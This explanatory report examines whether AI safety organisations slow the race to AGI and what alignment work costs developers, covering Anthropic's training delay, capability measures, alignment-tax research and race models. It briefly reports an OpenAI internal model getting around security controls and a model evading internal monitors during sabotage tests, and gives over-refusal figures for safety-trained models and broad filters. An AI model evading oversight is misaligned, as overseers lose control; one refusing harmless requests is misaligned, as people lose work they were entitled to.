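# Whether AI safety organisations slow the race to AGI, and who pays for alignment work

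## The two questions, the actors and how pace is measured

AI safety organisations are the companies, research groups, campaigners, funders and public bodies whose stated main purposes include reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some also build advanced AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the few developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how far a system acts as its developers and users intend). No incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Google was still releasing models, and Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth Gemini 4 model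 in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

That situation raises two questions. The first is whether safety organisations collectively slow the development of frontier models, and so delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The second is who pays for alignment work, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems act as intended. An organisation can affect one of these without affecting the other. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and it pays their salaries whether or not their work delays the world's best model. A government could halt all training by law and fund no alignment research. The alignment tax, the extra cost of an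 aligned system over an unaligned one, connects the two questions, because a developer that bears it while its rivals don't may lose ground to them.

### Five kinds of safety actor

Frontier companies with a safety mission, of which Anthropic is the clearest example, have the most direct influence because they decide when to train and release their own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic also has an indirect influence, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He says that Anthropic publishes safety techniques others can adopt, and that its practices attract staff whom rivals then want to win back. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. The evidence for this is his own recollection. He concedes that the method works better for the leading company, and that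 being ahead speeds up the field.

OpenAI is harder to classify. It delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around its security controls (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

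Evaluators test models and examine companies' claims about them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. It influences companies and governments by publishing its findings. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Its position is weakest where it depends on companies for access. When METR studied Anthropic's rate of progress in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

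Campaign groups try to influence public opinion and legislators. PauseAI organises protests for a halt to frontier training, and the Future of Life Institute organised a statement against building superintelligence in October 2025. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* names Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and an AI adviser to the Pope among the people behind the statement, and US Representative Don Beyer among its endorsers.

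Funders decide which safety research, evaluation and campaigning can exist outside the companies' own budgets. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a large funder. Individual donors matter too, and some give to election campaigns. Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his run for Congress, on a platform that included AI safety. Transformer found that many readers of the forum LessWrong reported giving him the legal maximum.

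Public institutes give governments their own technical knowledge. The best known, the UK's AI Security Institute, was among the outside bodies that tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The institute can advise ministers and developers but has no legal power to stop a release. Governments also pool evidence. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes an International AI Safety Report backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, which needed an update within its first year because the field had advanced.

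Only the companies can change a training date on their own. The other four kinds of actor have to work through the companies, or through a legislature that can compel them.

### Four meanings of "slowing"

People who say that an organisation slows AI may have any of four things in mind:

- The best model anywhere, released or not, reaches a given level of capability at a later date.
- The public gets access to that level of capability at a later date.
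- One company's lead over its rivals shrinks.
- Developers do more safety work for each unit of capability they add, whatever happens to the dates.

An invented case with two companies shows how much these can differ. Company A will finish training a model on 1 January and release it on 1 February. Company B will finish training an equally capable model on 1 April and release it on 1 May. For now, neither company reacts to the other.

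| Change of plan | First such model anywhere | First public release | A's lead in training | Safety work per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trains six weeks late | Six weeks later | Six weeks later | Falls from three months to about seven weeks | Rises only if A spends the time on safety |
| B trains six weeks late | No change | No change | Grows to about four and a half months | Rises only if B spends the time on safety |
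| A trains on time but holds the release for two months | No change | Two months later | No change | Rises only if A spends the time on safety |
| A hires more alignment researchers and keeps every date | No change | No change | No change | Rises |

If A delays by four months, B gets there first, on 1 April. The world waits three months longer for such a model, and A goes from three months ahead to one month behind. A leader acting alone can't delay the world's best model by more than its lead. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that leads are rarely more than a few months between US companies and rarely more than six to twelve months between US and Chinese models. If he is right, and rivals carry on as before, a single US company that stops can delay the world's best model by a few months at most.

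The difference between training and release also matters in practice. Anthropic's announcement concerned a model that did not exist yet, and the company kept releasing finished models, so customers saw no slowdown in November. Fable 5.2 had gone on sale earlier that month and taken first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

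### Two measures of pace

Researchers try to gauge the pace of AI development by measuring models' capabilities and plotting them against time. Release dates alone don't show whether development is fast or slow, because a company can release four models in seven weeks and improve little with each.

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field. A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and no single benchmark stays useful for long, because the best models soon solve nearly all of it. The index therefore combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, drawn from more than three dozen. Because different models have been tested on different benchmarks, Epoch uses the models with several scores to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others, and then places every model on one scale. The scale is arbitrary,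 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, fixed at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only the distance between two models is meaningful, as Globaia explains, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150.

The record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch later scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. The baseline is therefore 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the start date.

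The index cannot reliably detect a six-week delay in a single model. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress comes to about 1.6 points. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months of progress. A change of slope that lasted a year or two, across many models, would be much more likely to show. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move older scores by a few points.

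METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. METR rates tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, that length was 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model itself may need far less time. Its horizon fell to 27 minutes at a success rate of 80%, so the longer figure doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with five hours of work.

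The horizon grows exponentially. Bengio and colleagues cite a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which implies that it doubled at least every four and a half months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year.

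The errors are large here too. METR's upper estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, more than four times the central figure, which METR attributed to limited test data. Six weeks of growth at the recent rate would lengthen the horizon by only about a quarter, well within that error. The test also has too few long tasks. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the best models had reached that range by then.

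Both measures lean towards work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes tune models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real applications. Both measures also usually cover only the models that outsiders can test, which mattered a good deal in 2026. METR spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and included unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump. METR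 cautioned, according to Infobae, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

### What would have happened otherwise

Claiming that a safety actor slowed development means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without that actor or decision. Nobody can observe that alternative history, and the obvious substitutes for it can mislead.

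One substitute for knowing what would have happened without a delay is the old trend, but it can mislead in either direction. Suppose the Epoch index gains 14 points in the year after Anthropic's delay, the same rate as before. The delay could still have slowed progress. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, and if that effect was spreading, the gain without the delay might have been 20 points. The trend can also make a delay seem to have worked when it didn't. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos model might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain. A slowdown after such a jump would look like restraint even if nobody had held anything back.

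A delay at a single company is naturally measured against the original schedule, which outsiders rarely see. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date or will see the day training starts. But the post also reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already told investors of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A date therefore probably did move, though outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how far. The reaction of rivals is even harder to reconstruct. In the invented case above, B might slow down once A stopped pressing it, or speed up because it now had a chance to take the lead, so the same six-week delay could have opposite effects on the world's best model.

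Amodei makes the largest claim of this kind, that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. A crude test of Anthropic's effect on pace is to remove its models from Epoch AI's list of thirteen reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one, Fable 5, from Anthropic. Without Fable 5, the record in June 2026 would be 0.8 points lower, a difference of about three weeks of progress. This suggests that Anthropic's existence barely moved the public frontier in either direction, but only if OpenAI would have built its ten models on the same dates with one fewer serious competitor, and if Anthropic's researchers would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

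## What alignment work costs a developer

To make a model safer, a developer can delay it, hire more researchers, use computing power to check what its models do, or sell a model that refuses some of what customers ask for. The term "alignment tax" covers what the developer gives up in each case. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with making the term popular. In a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara note that the word "tax" can mislead, because a developer may lose time or performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to so high that nobody could use the aligned system.

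Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or finding ways to align the kinds companies already build.

### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, separates three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

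A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. Researchers usually measure it as a fall in benchmark scores. Leike prefers to measure how much extra computing the aligned model needs, each time it runs, to match the unaligned model's score. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing and the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers to one question in ten, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the three extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%. Computing has a price, so a company can compare this tax with its other costs.

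A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, including researchers' time, human raters and extra training. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cost roughly 5–20% of what OpenAI had spent developing GPT-3. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so the same work would take up a smaller share of a bigger model's budget.

A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release. For OpenAI, it was about nine months with GPT-3 and later fell to about three because the company could reuse code and data. Leike expected the saving to be temporary because more capable models would need different techniques, especially once they did work that people struggle to check.

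When rivals are close, Leike worries most about a performance tax. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, because a business that rents a model over the internet can easily switch to another. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he concedes that the products differed in other ways. A development tax is easier to bear because customers never notice it and it doesn't grow with every request. Delays matter more the closer the rivals are. If Amodei is right that US companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months, a three-month alignment process could use up the whole lead.

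### Reasoning lost in safety training

Amanda Askell and colleagues were the first to study the alignment tax, in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). OpenAI then found that early versions of InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests of translation and question answering, and recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary training text back in. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work in which models also lost some reading comprehension after training on human feedback. Merging models was the best remedy, but a slight loss remained.

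Researchers found much larger losses in reasoning models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took s1.1-32B, an open model already trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. They tried two sets of examples, one with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal, and the other with long reasoning before the answer. They tested each version on three sets of hard mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

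| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With safety training on long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With safety training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but left it worse at these problems than before it learned to reason. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the development tax in this case was trivial, despite the very large performance tax.

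The loss varied a good deal between models. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost only one percentage point on a science test after training on the long examples, but it still answered 42% of the harmful questions, down from 51%. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer.

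Several groups have since tried to reduce this loss, for instance by freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. One of the newest attempts comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. At every training step their method works out two directions in which to adjust the model: *s*, which improves safety, and *r*, which improves reasoning. If the two conflict, the product *s·r* is negative, and a step along *s* harms reasoning roughly in proportion to it. The method then replaces *s* with

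*s′ = s − (s·r / r·r) r*

which removes only the part of *s* that works against *r*. To a first approximation, safety training then no longer harms reasoning, although smaller losses can still build up over many steps.

A model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) went from an average score of 73.35 to 73.84 across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. Its score on WildJailbreak, a test of resistance to harmful and manipulative prompts, rose from 56 to 100. The average score of a model half that size fell by 0.7 points.

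Safety training increased refusals instead. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of harmless questions that look dangerous, and the safety-trained one refused 22.33%, even after Sun and colleagues had added training against needless refusals. Without that addition, the figure was 47.67%. The model with the good reasoning scores is probably the version that refused nearly half of the harmless questions, because the published safety scores for the two are identical. Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals, since few of them ask questions designed to look dangerous. Still, a paper that defines the tax as lost reasoning can report eliminating it even if the model has become less useful in another way.

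### Filters and wrongly refused requests

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add misuse classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. These classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filter raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Some specialists were affected much more than this average. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test, but 26% of those in a harder test written at PhD level.

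In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut the computation needed to a small fraction by checking in two stages. First, a simple formula called a linear probe checks every exchange for signs of harmful content, using internal numbers the model already produces as it writes. Only suspicious exchanges then go to a classifier that needs more computation. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each fragment of text, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

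Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used 3.5% as much computing as the older design, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the new design accounts for only part of that fall, because the older design refused only 0.073% of queries when the team rebuilt it for comparison. All these figures come from Anthropic's own staff.

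Later in 2026 Anthropic deliberately accepted more wrongly refused requests so that it could release a model sooner. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that the company did this to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and some of the triggers were justified. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the company chose to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, and that this margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. Biology was one of the affected topics, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that starting with a very broad filter let the company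 give customers the model while it went on refining the filter.

Strict models can differ widely in how much harmless work they refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models handled biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. Chance could explain the difference between the two models on toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences.

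### A worked example

Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $100 million a week, or $5.2 billion a year. Running the model costs 40% of revenue, which leaves $60 million a week. Classifiers add 1% to the computing bill and wrongly refuse 0.05% of requests, and the company loses each refused request's share of revenue. The company also launches six weeks late and has nothing else to sell in the meantime.

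Over a year, the extra computing costs 1% of $2.08 billion, or $21 million. The refusals cost 0.05% of $5.2 billion, or about $3 million. The delay costs six weeks at $60 million a week, or $360 million, which is about fifteen times the other two combined. Each of the other rows in the table changes one part of the example.

| Assumptions | Extra computing | Wrong refusals | Six-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
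| As above | $21 million | $3 million | $360 million |
| An older model earns $80 million a week during the delay | $21 million | $3 million | $72 million |
| First-generation classifiers, with 23.7% more computing and 0.38% refusals | $493 million | $20 million | $360 million |
| Broad safeguards, where 5% of requests go to a weaker model and lose half their value | $21 million | $130 million | $360 million |

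The second row is closer to the position of a large developer, which keeps selling its existing models during the delay and loses only the extra income the new one would have brought. In that case, the delay still costs more than the computing for efficient classifiers, but computing would cost more than the delay if the overhead rose above about 3.5%. With the first-generation classifiers, computing would cost nearly seven times as much as the delay.

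The example also helps explain Anthropic's choice with Fable 5. Broad safeguards cost the company in the example $2.5 million for each week it sells the model, while each week of waiting costs it $12 million to $60 million. It does better to launch with crude filters and improve them later, as long as customers tolerate the refusals.

Customers may leave, and the figures are most fragile here because the company also loses a departing customer's future spending. If refusals drove away customers worth 11.5% of revenue for a year, they would cost as much as the full six-week delay. The delay itself would cost another $156 million if a rival used the six weeks to win 5% of the company's customers for a year. Customer losses are hard to forecast, and a company that fears them will treat even a short delay as expensive.

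### When alignment pays for itself

The alignment tax can also be negative. A raw language model is difficult to use because it only continues text and hasn't been trained to help. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike thought most of OpenAI's customers would still choose the aligned model even if the company spent a lot of extra computing on the raw one. The human-feedback training that made these models better behaved also made them much better products. *The case for a negative alignment tax* therefore questions the usual assumption that a tax of zero is the best a developer can hope for.

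Some writers call such a case an alignment windfall, meaning safety work that a company expects to raise its profits within about a year. Companies need no persuading to do such work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to lose data or make unauthorised transactions, and that it handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. These improvements are likely examples, because businesses would pay for all of them. The tests are OpenAI's own. They compare two products rather than an aligned and an unaligned version of the same model, so some of the gain may come from greater capability.

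Commercial gains from alignment work probably can't pay for all of it. Customers reward behaviour they notice, such as following instructions or leaving their files alone. A filter that stops somebody else from making a weapon protects the public, but the customer sees only the occasional refusal. Leike notes that the InstructGPT comparison left out content restrictions, which are most likely to still carry a positive tax.

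### Expensive safeguards for a few dangerous tasks

If some safeguards will always cost money, a developer could reserve the most expensive ones for the small share of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. A safeguard that made computing 100 times as expensive would be unaffordable if applied to every task, but applying it to 0.1% of the computing would add only about 10% to the total bill. In general, if a share *p* of the computing becomes *k* times as expensive, the extra cost as a share of the original bill is *p*(*k* − 1), plus the cost of finding the dangerous tasks.

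Anthropic's classifiers work on this principle, and they show that finding the suspicious cases can cost more than dealing with them. In an intermediate version of the system, a light classifier read everything and passed on about 10% of traffic, yet it accounted for 77% of the total cost. The probe solved that problem, but it still passed on 5.5% of traffic to find the 0.05% that the system finally flagged. If a second stage cost 100 times as much as running the model, checking 5.5% of the computing would multiply the whole bill by more than six. A developer that wanted such a safeguard would need a sorter about 55 times as selective, and the safeguard would not check any dangerous request that the sorter missed.

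Counting tasks may also understate the cost. Building the next frontier model is an obvious candidate for the strictest treatment, and it might be one project among thousands yet account for a tenth of an AI company's computing bill.

Sorting requests by topic works best against misuse, because a request for help with a weapon can usually be recognised by its subject. It works less well against misbehaviour by the model itself, which could happen during an ordinary programming job. OpenAI says it monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, "with significant compute cost", rather than trying to pick out a dangerous 0.1% of the model's work. The company also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage, so a sorter that uses little compute might miss the most important cases. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched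 models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company also checks every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, including the files and search results that the model reads. These checks need little enough compute to run on every request.

The proposal looks strongest for a developer's internal work. Leike's example is using AI to do alignment research. If that research would take 1% of the cost of developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%. The company would lose no customers because of the tax, and it would know in advance which tasks needed the extra spending. This calculation holds only if the tax stays about the same across generations of models, because otherwise the costs compound.

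## Why developers who fear disaster still race

The fear of losing customers to faster rivals, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes, could explain why a company indifferent to disaster cuts its safety work, but not why people would hurry towards a technology that they think might kill them and everyone else. They fear a common hazard, a risk of disaster that falls on every developer and on the public, whoever causes it. Economists and philosophers have tried to explain the hurry with mathematical models. Several of these adapt research on patent races, which goes back to the late 1970s, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

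### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

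A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At *µ* = 1, the most capable team possible leads the least capable by as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

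Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The team goes on cutting until the gain matches the loss:

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

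or complete safety if that figure is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Real teams might reach it gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in answer to the others. With *µ* = 1, two bitter rivals settle on a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. Five bitter rivals settle on 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so the extra danger that it would cause by winning weighs less in its decision.

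How much risk teams take depends on what they know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones take more care. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest always wins, and it can keep its safety level as high as Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team and *e* is the enmity between them. If it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to take bigger risks to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, the strongest team can therefore maintain a safety level of 0.3 against a bitter rival (*e* = 1), and 0.6 against one with half the enmity.

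Putting *µ* = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every case in the table, more teams and more hostility increase the danger, and the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Outside the table, extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

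The result about information is awkward for evaluators such as METR, whose published measurements help companies see how close their rivals are. It would be a mistake to conclude much from this result, though.

The teams in the model choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements. An agreement would depend on each side knowing what the other was doing, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

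### More companies, each with less to spend on safety

AI developers have limited researchers and computing power to allocate. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how competing firms divide such resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole shifts towards speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it comes. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race.

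A much simpler contest with different formulas produces the same two effects. In it, *n* firms share a fixed pool of resources equally. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The probability that the winner's AGI is safe is twice the fraction of the whole pool that the winner spent on safety, so there would be no risk if the winner spent half the pool on safety. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 100 in a disaster.

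When no firm can do better by changing its own budget, each puts this share of its resources into speed:

*f* = (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1)

and the winner's AGI is safe with probability

*q* = 4/(3*n* − 1)

The expected value of reaching AGI is then 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*).

| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected value of reaching AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | +60 |
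| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 64% | −27 |
| 5 | 29% | 71% | −43 |

Firms don't become much more reckless as the field grows from two firms to four, since the share of resources each spends on speed rises only from 20% to 29%. Most of the extra danger comes from dividing the industry's resources among more firms. The winner has put 40% of those resources into safety when there are two firms, but only 18% when there are four.

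If one of four firms quits while the others carry on, it still faces a 64% chance of disaster, so it expects to lose 64. If it stays, it faces the same risk but has a one in four chance of the prize, so it expects to lose about 55. Each firm therefore does better by staying, although all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. Dziuda likewise explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

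The simplified contest leaves out time, so it can't reproduce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' findings about timing. In their model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, the extra resources also make AGI safer, because firms put some of them into safety, but above the critical number of firms they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find consolidation, or a cautious public project that competes with private firms, more promising in some settings.

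They also find that a firm can benefit from slowing down if it can convincingly commit to doing so, because its rivals should then slow down too. This matters for Anthropic's delay, since a rival might instead speed up to take the lead. The prediction applies only if rivals believe the commitment, and Anthropic's is weak because the company can end its postponement of at least six weeks whenever it likes.

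The effect of adding more competitors is less certain than the effect of having one at all. Polborn, one of the three authors, reached a different result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes the group less reckless. Whether a merger between AI companies would reduce risk therefore depends on which model is closer to the truth. In both models, a developer with a competitor has a reason to take risks.

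### Moving first at an expected loss

Someone might still expect a sufficiently terrible disaster to stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. Two players, such as the United States and China, can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*. It works safely with probability *π*, and is then worth *V* to whoever deploys it first. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, their expected payoffs are:

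Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large the disaster. The size of the disaster does affect whether deployment is worthwhile in itself, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a net loss.

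Suppose racing costs 10, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each player 100. Racing is the better choice once AGI is worth 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. If AGI is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both try to lead. Doubling the cost of disaster to 200 leaves the first threshold at 12.5 but raises the second to 62.5, which widens the range in which players race at an expected loss.

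A planner who counted both players' losses would wait even longer. With the original figures, deployment is worthwhile for the two players together only when AGI is worth more than 62.5. A player who allowed only for its own share of the disaster would deploy once AGI was worth 37.5, which is still too soon for the pair.

The argument depends heavily on what happens when a player waits. Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of safety, so the player who waited gets a follower's payoff. If the rival would also hold back, the alternative to an expected loss of 10 is no loss. Elsewhere in the model, further safety research raises *π*, so both players would benefit from more time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, two firms that can change speed at any time may both pause. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could have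 a similar effect while a rival was far from being able to deploy, because the leader could then go back to weighing costs and benefits. But if the rival was close to deploying, a player who learned that it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

The cancellation also fails when the players don't trust each other's safety work equally. If a developer thinks that its own AGI would be safe with probability *π*₁ and its rival's with probability *π*₂, the advantage of leading becomes

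*π*₁*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂)

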